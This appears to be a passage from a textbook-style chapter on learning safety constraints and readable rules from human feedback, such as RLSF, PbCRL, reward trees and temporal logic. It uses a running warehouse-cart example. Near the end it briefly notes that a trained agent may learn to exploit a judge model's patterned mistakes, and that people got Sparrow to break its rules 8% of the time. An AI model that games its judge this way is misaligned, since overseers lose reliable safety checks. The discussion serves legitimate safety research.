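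Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated robot tasks. In seven, it reached about 80% or more of the return of the best run with a known cost function. Labels on whole runs were enough for the simpler tasks. In one of these, where a robot had to circle without leaving a safe strip, RLSF needed about 890 labelled runs and broke the limit on 1.9% of steps.

The tasks with small obstacles needed a label for every step, because the robot touched an obstacle only briefly. In Point Goal, where a simple robot drives to a target past obstacles, RLSF had an average return of 24.7 and a cost of 35.1, below the threshold of 40. A script that read the true cost labelled about 7,900 runs of 1,000 steps each, or nearly eight million steps, which is more than a team of human supervisors could label.

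The learned cost function could be reused for a different robot. The team learned it with the simple robot, leaving out inputs about the robot's own body, and then used it unchanged to train a four-legged robot on the same task. The four-legged robot had a cost of 37.3 and a return of 1.20, compared with 40.9 and 1.45 when trained with the true cost function. A warehouse that replaces its cart could try reusing its cost function if the new cart's sensors describe the floor in the same way.

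### Safe RLHF and separate questions

A supervisor who prefers a slow, dry trip to a fast, wet one has weighed speed against safety, but her answer does not show how. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method for language models, avoids this problem by asking people separately which of two replies is more helpful and which is less harmful. People also label replies as safe or unsafe. The method fits a reward model to the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model to the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels. It then trains the language model using a Lagrange multiplier to keep average cost below a threshold.

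The cart's shortcut would rank higher on speed and its detour higher on safety. The managers could later choose a stricter threshold without asking anyone to compare the trips again.

Li and colleagues tested Safe RLHF on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with human labels. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare the model's replies before and after this training. Safe RLHF won 76.5% of comparisons on harmlessness and 79.4% on helpfulness, while training on the helpfulness reward alone won 60.7% and 72.5%. The helpfulness reward therefore made replies less harmful even without a cost model, so this is an easier test than the robot tasks where safety and performance conflict.

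Latham and Moharrami analyse a similar arrangement, in which two groups of people answer separately. The policy maximises the first group's average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$, while the second group's average reward must reach a set minimum. For a given multiplier, the best policy has the same form as in the wrong-drawer example, with a weighted sum of the two groups' rewards as the score:

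$$\pi_\lambda(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid x)\,e^{\left(\hat r_1(x,a)+\lambda\hat r_2(x,a)\right)/\eta}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $a$ the reply, and $\eta$ the strength of the penalty. Software then only has to search for $\lambda$. Suppose there are two replies, the reference policy chooses them equally often, and $\eta$ is 1. The first reply is worth 1 to the first group and 0 to the second, and the second reply is the reverse. If the second group must average 0.6, the multiplier is 1.41 and the policy gives the second reply 60% of the time.

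The fitted rewards contain errors, so the true average might be below 0.6. Latham and Moharrami calculate how large the error could be, given the amount of data, and raise the requirement by that amount. If the second group's reward could be wrong by 0.1, the required average becomes 0.7, which takes a multiplier of 1.85. The true average then meets the original minimum with high probability. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the minimum is expressed on the same scale as the reward. The guarantee covers only the average over prompts, so a particular reply can still be very bad for the second group.

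Latham and Moharrami's experiment used about 74,000 comparisons of language-model replies, with separate judgements of safety and helpfulness. It maximised safety while requiring a minimum level of helpfulness. The average shortfall in helpfulness dropped from 0.239 to 0.001, but these scores came from the learned reward itself, and they note that the scores do not measure how well the model serves people in practice.

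### PbCRL and the dead zone

Li and colleagues argue that the standard Bradley–Terry fit underestimates the average cost in robot tasks. One collision can leave a robot among obstacles and lead to several more, so a few trajectories have very large costs and the cost distribution is heavy-tailed. The fit tends to produce a more symmetric distribution, as in the ten-trip example, where it gave the worst trip a cost of 5 instead of 30.

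Their method, Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), changes the loss for safety labels. If $\epsilon$ is 1 for a safe trajectory and 0 for an unsafe one, the new loss is

$$-\epsilon\ln\sigma\!\left(-\hat C(\tau)\right)-(1-\epsilon)\ln\sigma\!\left(\hat C(\tau)-\delta\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\delta$ is the width of a "dead zone" above the threshold. With $\delta$ = 0 this is the ordinary loss. A positive $\delta$ makes the software push unsafe trajectories further up before the loss becomes small.

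Suppose a trajectory is labeled unsafe and has an estimated cost of 0.5. Under the ordinary loss, the upward push on its cost is $1-\sigma(0.5)=0.378$. A dead zone of 1 increases this push to $1-\sigma(-0.5)=0.622$ and doesn't change the push on trajectories labeled safe.

Using the safety labels alone, with $\delta = 1$, the fitted cost of the shortcut rises from 0.5 to 1.1 and that of the detour from −1.5 to −1.4. To keep its average learned cost from exceeding 0, the cart can now take the shortcut on at most about 55% of trips, down from about 75%.

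PbCRL adds two terms to this loss. The first is the usual loss for comparisons. The second favors cost estimates that are spread out, because nearly equal costs give the agent little to learn from. On the Goal task, the second term lowered the cost measured halfway through training from 24.8 to 18.4 and raised the final return from 20.7 to 23.4. It made no difference to the final cost, and giving it ten times the weight ruined training.

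The software learns the cost function from 18,000 answers about recorded trajectories before the agent starts training, then from 2,000 answers about the agent's own behaviour once training has started. In this second stage, it also adjusts the dead zone to bring the share of trajectories the model classifies as unsafe closer to the share the judge labels unsafe.

The table shows the results on Goal, where the true cost had to average 20 or less. The plain Bradley–Terry fit is Safe RLHF's cost model, which the team adapted to robots. Each number is the average of five runs.

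| Cost function used in training | True cost (threshold 20) | Learned cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost, known in advance | 20.70 | – | 23.50 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry fit | 26.97 | 0.12 (threshold 0) | 24.26 |
| RLSF | 8.20 | 89.52 (threshold 20) | 5.78 |
| PbCRL | 18.50 | 0.50 (threshold 0) | 23.41 |

The agent trained on the plain fit met its learned constraint almost exactly but exceeded the true threshold by about a third. The same happened on two harder navigation tasks, where its cost was 41.9 with a threshold of 35 and 50.8 with a threshold of 40. PbCRL stayed just below the threshold on both.

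The problem did not show up in classification accuracy. On the hardest of these tasks, the plain fit classified 82% of trajectories correctly and PbCRL 80%, but only PbCRL led to a safe policy. On a walking task, the plain fit did lead to a safe policy, with a true cost of 4.91 against a threshold of 5 and a higher return than PbCRL's.

### How far the PbCRL evidence goes

Li and colleagues say they prove that the dead zone recovers the heavy tail. They argue that it pushes the costs of unsafe trajectories up more strongly, so these costs are higher after any number of training steps, and a larger share of trajectories therefore have costs above any given level. Adding 1 to the cost of every unsafe trajectory would also satisfy that conclusion, without changing the tail's shape. The proof also treats each trajectory's cost as a separate number, whereas in a neural network a change to one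 affects the others.

The safety loss cannot measure how unsafe a trajectory is. Trajectories with true costs of 25 and 200 both get the label "unsafe", and if their estimated costs are equal, the loss applies the same gradient to both estimates. Comparisons can put the two in order, but the estimated gap between them may still be far too small.

The team's experiments show that a larger shift can make the fit worse. On Goal, the distance between the learned and true cost distributions was 38.9 with no dead zone, 16.8 with a width of 1 and 29.1 with a width of 2. The widest dead zone raised costs the most and produced an overly cautious agent. A width of 1 worked well on these tasks, but the width would have to be tuned separately for the warehouse.

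The match between distributions may not fully explain PbCRL's success. On a simulated driving task with a blocked road, the distances were almost the same for PbCRL (5.9) and the plain fit (6.0), but the plain fit consistently led to unsafe driving.

The paper lists its assumption of noise-free feedback as a limitation, but an appendix tests the method with some wrong labels. On Goal, with 10% of labels wrong, PbCRL's distance from the true distribution rose to 36.8, still below the plain fit's 60.1. With 30% wrong, PbCRL was slightly further away than the plain fit (82.8 against 79.6). The appendix reports only these distances for the test, not whether agents trained on the noisy labels were safe.

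In the robot and car tests, software generated all the labels from the true cost. The recorded trajectories in the first stage came from an agent trained with the true cost function and threshold. Such an agent probably spends much of its time near the threshold, where labels are most informative. A warehouse operator who does not yet know the constraint has no such agent and would have to start with worse data. Only the language-model test used human labels. In that test, PbCRL scored 82.1% on harmlessness, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF, and about one point higher on helpfulness.

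The comparison with RLSF is not like for like. Li and colleagues attribute RLSF's caution to labels on long segments, a weakness that Chirra and colleagues had already reported. With one-step labels, RLSF came close to the known-cost result on the RLSF paper's version of Goal. The cost of 8.20 is therefore good evidence against using RLSF with long segments when violations are brief, but little evidence about how RLSF performs with short segments.

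### Answers that mix the task with safety

It is not always possible to ask people separate questions about reward and safety. A company may, for example, have a large set of old comparisons in which people chose the behaviour they preferred. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) study the case where people want different things from the agent but all object to the same unsafe behaviour. They model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared term of $-K$ for every unsafe step.

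If the penalty is large enough, everyone ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one, and a single reward fitted to unlimited answers will do the same. The requirement is

$$K>2L\,\max|r_{\text{user}}|$$

where $L$ is the length of the trajectory and $r_{\text{user}}$ is the personal part of the reward at one step. For trips of 100 steps and personal preferences worth up to 0.1 points per step, the penalty has to exceed 20.

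The fitted reward also includes the supervisors' personal goals. With ten possible trajectories, a group that supplies more than 90% of the answers determines the entire ranking, and a smaller share can be enough. Engineers who add this reward to a new task's reward also add the majority's goals along with its caution. If most of the old answers came from supervisors who liked slow trips, a cart with an urgent delivery would still drive slowly.

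Lin and Brown combine policies instead of rewards. Their software infers from each person's answers a vector describing what that person wants, and learns a policy for each vector. For a new task, it uses only that task's reward to train a higher-level policy that decides at every step which of the learned policies should act. Since each learned policy avoids unsafe behaviour, their combinations should usually avoid it too. The method has no explicit cost function or threshold, so engineers cannot adjust how much risk the agent takes by changing one number.

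The table shows averages over six simulated tasks. A return of 1 matches that of an agent trained with the true safety signal, and a cost of 1 matches that of an agent that ignores safety.

| Training method | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus a reward fitted to safety-only answers | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Task reward plus a reward fitted to mixed answers, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
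| Combined policies, learned through fitted rewards | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Combined policies, learned by contrastive preference learning | 0.92 | 0.02 |

When one group supplied ten times as many answers as the others, the average return of the combined policies fell by less than 0.02, while adding the fitted reward lowered it by at least 0.1. On a task where the agent had to reach a target, however, the first version of the combined policies did worse, with a cost of 0.17 against 0.10 for adding the reward. Wrong labels also made the combined policies less safe but hardly affected their return, so an engineer who watched only the return would not notice. As in the other robot studies, software supplied the answers.

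The safety-only answers gave the best results of any learned signal. The warehouse should ask its supervisors about safety separately, if it still can, before trying to extract a constraint from old answers.

### Ranked groups of demonstrations

People can also sort behaviour into groups such as good, bad and very bad. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) uses such groups to infer which features of a task people object to and how strongly. Sorting 30 demonstrations into three groups of ten produces 300 comparisons, because each demonstration is preferred to every one in a worse group.

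Ordinary comparisons don't show that "very bad" is much worse than "bad". The person therefore also states roughly how the gaps between groups compare, and the software turns this into a margin $m$ for each pair of groups. The predicted chance that demonstration $i$ beats demonstration $j$ from a worse group is

$$\hat P(\tau^i\succ\tau^j)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\bar r^i-\bar r^j\right)-m\right)$$

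where $\bar r$ is the average reward per step and $\beta$ measures how consistent people's choices are. With $\beta$ = 1 and no margin, a gap of 2 gives a probability of 88%. With a margin of 2, the same probability needs a gap of 4. PbCRL's dead zone works in the same way, as a margin between unsafe trajectories and the threshold.

The software starts from a known reward for the task and a random guess about the constraints. At each step it either switches one feature on or off as a constraint or slightly changes one penalty. It keeps the change if this makes the rankings more probable. Otherwise it keeps the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old one, which stops the search from settling too early. Over many steps it collects a range of plausible constraints and reports the most probable. Because the search never trains a new policy, it needs much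 less computation than many earlier methods of inferring constraints from demonstrations.

Papadimitriou and Brown report that their method recovers constraints of different severity more accurately than existing methods. In one test environment, a point moving across a plane incurs a penalty of 10 for entering an orange region and 100 for entering a red one. The method treats each constraint as a fixed penalty added to the reward, so it does not locate a threshold. Engineers also have to trust the stated margins, because these largely determine the size of the penalties.

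### Guarantees from yes-or-no labels

All the methods so far let the agent behave unsafely during training. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2023) presents SABRE, an algorithm meant to prevent this. A judge says whether a given action in a given state is safe. SABRE keeps every candidate safety rule that fits the answers so far, lets the agent take only actions that all of these rules allow, and queries the judge about actions that only some of them allow.

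For example, suppose the engineers know that the floor becomes unsafe at some whole number of millimetres of water between 1 and 16. At first the cart may drive only on dry floor. A supervisor then says whether 8 millimetres is safe, which rules out half of the 16 possibilities. Four such answers identify the limit without the cart having to drive through unsafe water.

Under its technical assumptions, SABRE never takes an unsafe action during training and, with high probability, finds a policy close to the best safe one. The guarantee holds only if the true rule is among the candidates and the answers are correct. For example, if the danger depends on the type of floor as well as the depth of the water, the software may rule out every candidate or settle on a wrong one. Chirra and colleagues add that nobody had adapted the algorithm to complex environments and that labels on single actions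 are expensive to collect from people.

### Checking a learned constraint

As with a learned reward, engineers should test a learned constraint by having supervisors judge new trips that the trained agent makes. The engineers can then compare the share of trips the supervisors call unsafe with the share the cost model places above its threshold. Li and colleagues use this comparison during training to adjust the dead zone, but it is just as useful after training.

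Suppose the supervisors call 20 of 100 new trips unsafe and the model flags 12. The 95% confidence interval for the true violation rate runs from about 12% to 28%, so the rates alone are weak evidence of a fault. Comparing the labels trip by trip is more informative. If the model missed 11 unsafe trips and wrongly flagged three safe ones, it is probably not cautious enough. If it missed 11 and wrongly flagged 11, it would be unreliable even though it flagged as many trips as the supervisors did.

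Even when violation rates match, the average cost can still be wrong, because a trip far over the limit counts the same as one slightly over it. Where possible, engineers should compare the learned costs with a physical measurement. For example, the cart's moisture sensor could record how many metres the cart drives on wet floor.

The two kinds of error leave different signs.

| What to look at | Too cautious | Not cautious enough |
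|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | The model predicts more violations than people report | The model predicts fewer |
| True cost | Well below the threshold, often with a low return | Above the threshold, while the learned cost meets its limit |
| Lagrange multiplier | May keep rising, because no available policy meets the learned limit | Settles while the agent is still unsafe |
| Effect of more labels on the agent's behaviour | Often small | Usually corrects the error |

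The last row follows from an observation by Chirra and colleagues. If the cost model underestimates a danger, the agent encounters it, people label the result unsafe, and the model improves. But if the model overestimates a danger, the agent avoids it, so nobody labels the behaviour that would correct the mistake. This may be why RLSF became more cautious when the team kept only recent labels. Raising the threshold improved the results in one task where the bias was large. However, engineers do not know in advance how large the bias is, and raising the threshold too far removes the protection.

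If the learned constraint is too lax, the error is corrected only after the agent does something unsafe, so engineers should look for it in simulation or with a safety driver when the agent operates near people. To check whether the constraint is too strict, they can ask supervisors to label recorded trips that the model classifies as unsafe. If most are labelled safe, the constraint is too strict, and these labels should go into the next fit.

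The warehouse budgeted for 450 safety labels. It could use 300 to fit the cost function and the other 150 to check trips by the trained cart. If supervisors label none of those 150 trips unsafe, the true violation rate is below about 2% with 95% confidence. A cart that makes 200 trips a day could still make up to about four unsafe trips daily at that rate.

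## Putting what was learned into readable rules

Supervisors can test a learned cost function on new trips, but they cannot read it. If the cart keeps avoiding a dry aisle, the engineers have to search a neural network for the reason, or collect more labels and hope the next fit is better. With a written rule, such as "do not drive on wet floor when a dry route is open", they can look for mistakes before the cart moves and fix them by editing a few words. The managers can also debate what the rule should mean, such as whether a damp patch counts as wet, or whether a route is open if another cart will block it for ten seconds.

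Someone usually has to supply suitable terms for readable rules. If the cart has only a camera, software must first turn the images into statements such as "the floor is wet", and some of these will be wrong. A short rule also sets a sharp cutoff where people's opinions may change gradually. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) describe a similar trade-off, in which logical rules and lists of forbidden states are explainable, while methods that scale to complex problems produce constraints that are harder to interpret.

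### Rewards in the form of a tree

A decision tree sorts cases by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. In a reward tree, each question compares one feature of a step with a threshold. Every path ends in a leaf, and all the steps that reach the same leaf get the same reward. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, build such a tree from comparisons of whole trajectories in four stages:

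1. Use the Bradley–Terry model to estimate a return for each trajectory, treating it as a single item.
2. Divide each estimated return equally among the trajectory's steps, and set the reward of each leaf to the average over the steps in it.
3. Grow the tree from a single leaf by trying every available split and keeping the one that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted comparisons. Stop when no single split helps or the tree reaches a size limit.
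4. Remove splits one at a time, then choose the version with the lowest total of prediction errors and a penalty for each leaf.

If trajectory $i$ has an estimated return of $g_i$ and $T_i$ steps, of which $n_{i\ell}$ fall in leaf $\ell$, the reward of that leaf is

$$r_\ell=\frac{\sum_i n_{i\ell}\,(g_i/T_i)}{\sum_i n_{i\ell}}$$

Suppose the cart's supervisors compare three six-metre clips. The first stage gives the dry clip a return of 0, the half-wet clip −6 and the fully wet clip −12. Splitting on whether the floor is wet produces a tree with two leaves.

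| Is the floor wet? | Reward per metre | Steps in the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | −1.67 | Three metres at −1 and six at −2 |
| No | −0.33 | Six metres at 0 and three at −1 |

This tree gives the clips returns of −2, −6 and −10, which is the right order. But it assigns part of the penalty for the mixed clip's wet half to the dry half, so driving on dry floor also lowers the score. Over whole trips, this dry-floor penalty almost cancels the penalty for water. The 100-metre detour scores −33.3, and the 80-metre shortcut, with six wet metres, scores −34.7. An engineer who reads the tree can spot the dry-floor penalty and set it to 0, which changes the scores to 0 and −10.

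Bewley and colleagues compared trees with neural networks on three simulated flying tasks, in which an aircraft had to join another in formation, chase it, or land using it as a reference. Software made 1,000 comparisons among 200 trajectories, and the team repeated each experiment ten times. They measured how far the agent's true return fell short of the return it achieved when given the true reward, and expressed this as a percentage of a random policy's shortfall. The medians below include results for an older type of tree, which chooses splits to reduce the variance of the estimated rewards within each leaf.

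| Task | Neural network | Tree split by prediction errors | Tree split by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join formation | 0% | 12.0% | 28.4% |
| Chase | −3.0% | 4.0% | 12.6% |
| Land | 1.4% | 5.0% | 6.2% |

The networks did best on every task. The trees did worst at joining a formation, where the true reward was a simple weighted sum, probably because a tree approximates a smooth slope with a series of steps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap between trees and networks shrinks as the true reward becomes more complex, though they say this needs further experiments. On two tasks, the trees that split by prediction errors predicted the comparisons more accurately than the networks did, yet led to worse flying. Both types of model still worked when up to about 20% of the answers were wrong.

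The team examined the best tree for the chase task, which had 17 leaves. It had a split at an altitude of 50, below which the true reward drops sharply, and the agent went below this altitude in only eight of 500 flights. But the tree had no split near the ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft, and the smallest distance it split on was 43.3. One leaf rewarded the agent for being far away, based on a single step from one good flight.

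They could also trace a reward back to the answers that produced it. The leaf for flying too low contained 30 steps from four flights. In 49 comparisons, the judge chose between a flight that visited this leaf and one that visited only its neighbour, and it preferred the second every time. A neural network provides no such record. However, this is only one tree, chosen for its good results, and software supplied all the answers.

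### Rules in temporal logic

A tree that sees one step at a time cannot express an order of events. Temporal logic adds symbols for "always" (□), "eventually" (◇), "next" (○) and "until" (U). An engineer might translate "never enter a wet stretch while loaded" as

$$\square\,\neg(\text{loaded}\wedge\text{wet})$$

This means that there is no step at which the cart is both loaded and on wet floor. Taking "enter" literally gives a different formula:

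$$\square\left((\text{loaded}\wedge\neg\text{wet})\rightarrow\bigcirc\,\neg\text{wet}\right)$$

Under the second rule, if the cart is loaded and on dry floor, its next step must also be on dry floor. If a worker loads a cart already standing in water, the cart breaks the first rule but not the second.

Software can also measure a trajectory's robustness, which is how close it comes to breaking a formula. For the first formula, this could be the loaded cart's smallest distance from the water at any step. A trip that passes 0.4 metres from the water has a robustness of 0.4, and one that goes 0.2 metres into it has −0.2.

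*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) searches for formulas that explain demonstrations, without fixing their form in advance. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of formulas, swaps parts between them, changes their operators and fits their thresholds. A formula scores 0 if any demonstration breaks it. Otherwise, its score is the share of the learning agent's trajectories that break it, minus a penalty for the formula's length. A new agent then trains under the highest-scoring formula, and its trajectories help score candidates in the next search.

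Suppose the warehouse's human drivers sometimes cross wet floor with an empty cart, but never with a loaded one. In 100 trips, an agent that maximizes only its reward crosses wet floor 60 times with a loaded cart and 15 times with an empty one. The rule "never drive on wet floor" scores 0 because the drivers break it, while "never drive on wet floor while loaded" scores 0.60 before the length penalty. If the drivers had happened never to cross with an empty cart, the broader rule would have scored 0.75 and been chosen.

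In one of Cho and colleagues' simulated tasks, an agent had to avoid red regions at all times and blue regions until it reached a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the software recovered almost the same thresholds but put the "always avoid red" condition inside the "until". Apart from the small differences in thresholds, the learned rule differs from the true one only if the agent starts in a green region. In the team's tests, trajectories that obeyed example learned formulas broke the true rule 1.3% of the time in this task, 18.5% when the agent had to visit three regions in order, 0% when wiping a surface and 11.2% when inserting a peg.

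An earlier method finds rules about single steps. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) used it in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* to recover traffic rules from simulated cars. Their software works out how a car would drive if it ignored the rules. Among the actions that no observed car takes, it finds the one such a car would be most likely to take and marks it as forbidden in that situation. It then looks for a set of logical rules that excludes all the forbidden cases and allows everything observed, and repeats the process. At one junction, it learned that a car must stand still while another car is on its right.

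The team then trained new agents that could not take any action the rules forbade. The table shows how often agents broke at least one true traffic rule. The figures come from Baert's dissertation, *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior* (2025), which reprints the article.

| Agent | Traffic lights, in training | Traffic lights, afterwards | Priority to the right, in training | Priority to the right, afterwards |
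|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned rules | 32% | 3.6% | 13% | 0.43% |
| List of forbidden cases only | 25% | 1.1% | 9% | 0.36% |
| Logical rules | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The list and the rules came from the same number of search rounds, but the rules worked better because each one covered many situations that the list had not reached. However, the method needs hand-written definitions of terms such as "road" and "junction", and it assumes that no observed car breaks a rule. It can also produce wrong rules when there are too few observations. If the light was green whenever a car arrived, the method may produce a rule that forbids being in front of a red light, though someone reading the rules would probably notice the mistake.

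The warehouse could take forbidden cases from its supervisors' safety labels, so the software would not have to guess them. But labeling a six-second clip unsafe does not show which step was unsafe.

### Combining comparisons with written rules

Comparisons can also adjust a formula that an expert has already written. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, attach positive weights to its parts. If a formula has two conditions, with robustness $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, a trajectory's score is

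$$\min(w_1\rho_1,\;w_2\rho_2)$$

Suppose the loaded cart must avoid water and arrive on time, and each trip's score is its smallest weighted margin. On a common scale, a fast trip has margins of 1 for water and 3 for time, and a slow trip has margins of 2 and 1.5. With equal weights, the slow trip wins by 1.5 to 1. If supervisors prefer the fast trip, raising the weight on water to 4 makes it win by 3 to 1.5. A trip through the water has a negative margin, so it scores below both whatever the weights are. Comparisons can therefore change the ranking of safe trips without making an unsafe trip outrank a safe one.

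Karagulle and colleagues interpret the weights as the relative importance of each condition. This interpretation can be misleading, since raising the weight on water in this example made the distance from water matter less. The score depends on the smallest product, so a larger weight on a condition that the cart already satisfies can stop that condition from affecting the score.

To find the weights, the team took logarithms, which turn the products into sums, and used a standard solver to satisfy as many comparisons as possible. They tested this on Formula 1 results from Monza, with a formula covering starting position, laps completed, lap times, the gap to the car ahead and pit stops. Weights learned from three earlier races put 85.3% of pairs of cars in the right order in the 2025 race, counting cars that did not finish. Without the condition on lap times, accuracy was 90.2% on the training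 races but only 64.7% on the 2025 race, which shows that a formula made entirely of readable parts can still overfit.

Other work in this area includes *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) and *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (2026).

Rules can also take the place of human comparisons. In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2025), people write pass-or-fail tests for whole trajectories, along with numerical measures of progress. For the cart, one test might be "never on wet floor while loaded", with metres of wet floor crossed as the measure. Software ranks trajectories by how close they seem to passing every test, fits a return function to the rankings and divides the return into rewards for single steps. The paper reports that this matches or beats hand-written rewards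 on a set of simulated control tasks. People can read the tests, but the agent trains on a learned reward that may not follow them exactly.

### Principles in plain language

A language model can check a record of behaviour against a rule written in English without a formal definition of every term. This is useful for agents that are themselves language models, such as one that reads orders and dispatches the carts. People write principles, a second model judges the agent's behaviour against them, and the verdicts become part of the reward.

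Sparrow, a chat agent that DeepMind built in 2022, was an early example. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues wrote 23 rules for Sparrow and asked people whether its replies broke specific rules. The researchers trained a model to predict these judgements and used its predictions as part of Sparrow's reward. When people tried to make the trained agent break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time.

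Later that year, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* replaced human judgements of harmlessness with a model's. A language model first criticised and rewrote its own replies to follow written principles. A model then judged many pairs of replies, each time choosing the one that better fitted a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. These choices were used to train a reward model in the same way as human comparisons. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

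*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) breaks each rule into simple statements, such as "the reply contains an apology". A language model estimates whether each statement is true, and the method adds a weighted sum of these estimates to a reward for helpfulness. On a combined measure of avoiding unsafe replies and needless refusals, it scored 97.1, versus 91.7 for training on human feedback. Engineers can correct a statement without collecting new comparisons, although they may have to fit the weights again.

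More recent methods use written rules in other ways. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering, using a judge that is also given the rules. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge a separate checklist for each task.

### Recovering principles from comparisons

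If people have already compared many examples, software can try to write down the principles behind their choices. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues ask a language model to suggest principles that would explain individual comparisons. They group similar suggestions, keep one from each group, test how well each predicts people's choices, and combine the best few into a short constitution. A language model then uses the constitution to label the comparisons again. The share of labels that match people's choices measures how much of their judgement the constitution captures.

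This share is hard to interpret on its own, because the model can match many of the supervisors' choices without any principles. If it matches 80% without principles and 84% with the recovered ones, the principles have added only four percentage points. Findeis and colleagues also ran a test with the original labels reversed, so that the model's usual judgement was mostly wrong. The recovered principles improved agreement substantially in that test, which is better evidence that they carried information from the comparisons. Engineers should also measure agreement on comparisons that the software did not use to write the principles.

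The principles that best reproduce people's choices may not be the best ones for training. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that principles describing desirable behaviour matched human preferences better than prohibitions did, but that models trained on principles followed the prohibitions more reliably.

### When rules fail

Several rules can explain the same answers. If the cart was loaded in every clip, the supervisors' preference for the detour fits "avoid wet floor", "avoid wet floor while loaded" and "take the longer route" equally well. Readable rules make it easier to find a question that distinguishes them. A clip of an empty cart crossing the water would help distinguish the first two, and a comparison of two dry routes of different lengths would test the third.

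A judge can also misapply a correct rule. Suppose a language model checks the records of 1,000 trips, 20 of which break the rule. If it catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other trips, it flags 18 real violations and 49 acceptable trips. Only 27% of the flagged trips broke the rule. If the model's mistakes follow a pattern, training may teach the agent to exploit them. Engineers should therefore have people check some of the trips that the judge passed as well as those it flagged.

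Even with the right rule and a reliable judge, a trained agent can break the rule. When Cho and colleagues trained agents on the peg task with holes at new angles, 63.3% of trajectories broke the true rule, mostly by small amounts. They attribute this partly to counting even a brief lapse as a violation, and partly to their training method, which let the agent accept some violations in exchange for more reward. Baert and colleagues' agents never broke a traffic rule because software removed the forbidden actions before the agents chose, but this works only if a program can recognise those actions in advance.

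## Telling a learned rule from a learned reward

The supervisors chose the detour in 88 of 100 comparisons. They may think driving through water is acceptable if it saves enough, or they may think the cart should never do it. A penalty in the reward lets the agent drive through water whenever it gains more than the penalty, while a strict limit applies however much it could gain. With the penalty of 4 that the engineers fitted, the cart avoids the water as long as the shortcut saves less than 4 points. If a longer detour raises the saving to 6, the cart will drive through the water, but under a strict limit it would still take the detour.

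### Prices, limits and habits

A readable rule can be a price or a limit, and so can a function that nobody can read.

| | Used as a price | Enforced as a limit |
|---|---|---|
| People can read it | "Lose 4 points for each wet stretch crossed" | "Never cross a wet stretch" |
| People cannot read it | A neural network that gives wet floor a low reward | A neural network that scores cost, with a threshold on the total |

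Rule-based rewards for language models turn readable statements into parts of the reward, so a reply that breaks one can make up the loss by being more helpful. Baert and colleagues instead enforced their traffic rules as limits by removing the forbidden actions. An engineer who finds "never cross a wet stretch" in a settings file should therefore check whether the training code uses it to adjust the reward or to remove actions.

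A policy can also avoid water without a stored penalty or limit. For example, a cart that copies human drivers may avoid water only because it turns left at a junction where the drivers did. Engineers can detect a habit like this by changing the warehouse. In the table, the carts with a penalty or a limit are retrained after each change, but the cart with a habit is not, because it has no stored reward or limit to retrain on.

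| Change | Habit of taking the detour | Price of 4 | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The water is now on the detour | Drives through it | Takes the shortcut | Takes the shortcut |
| The shortcut now saves 6 points | Takes the detour | Drives through the water | Takes the detour |
| Someone closes the detour | Unpredictable | Drives through the water | Waits |

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested an idealised imitator at a simulated road junction. It stored the policies behind a set of safe demonstrations and used whichever scored best on the current reward. The imitator outperformed their constraint-learning method when the task and the traffic stayed the same. But it did much worse when all the demonstrations were of left and right turns and the car had to go straight on, and it drove unsafely when the surrounding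 drivers became aggressive.

### Varying the saving

To find out whether the supervisors are applying a penalty or a strict rule, the engineers can change how much the shortcut saves. The shortcut is 80 metres long and each metre travelled loses 0.1 points, so a longer dry route increases the saving. The table shows how often supervisors should choose the dry trip if they assign a penalty of 4 to the water, and how often if they follow a strict rule but answer wrongly 12% of the time.

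| Length of the dry trip | Saving from the shortcut | Dry trip chosen, price of 4 | Dry trip chosen, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 2 points | 88% | 88% |
| 120 metres | 4 points | 50% | 88% |
| 140 metres | 6 points | 12% | 88% |

All 100 original comparisons had a saving of 2, where the two explanations make the same prediction, so even thousands more at that saving would not distinguish them. With a saving of 6, the supervisors should choose the dry trip in about four of 30 comparisons if they weigh the saving against a penalty of 4, and in about 26 if they follow the rule. If one of these explanations is correct and the errors are independent, the majority of five answers at this saving would identify it about 99% of the time.

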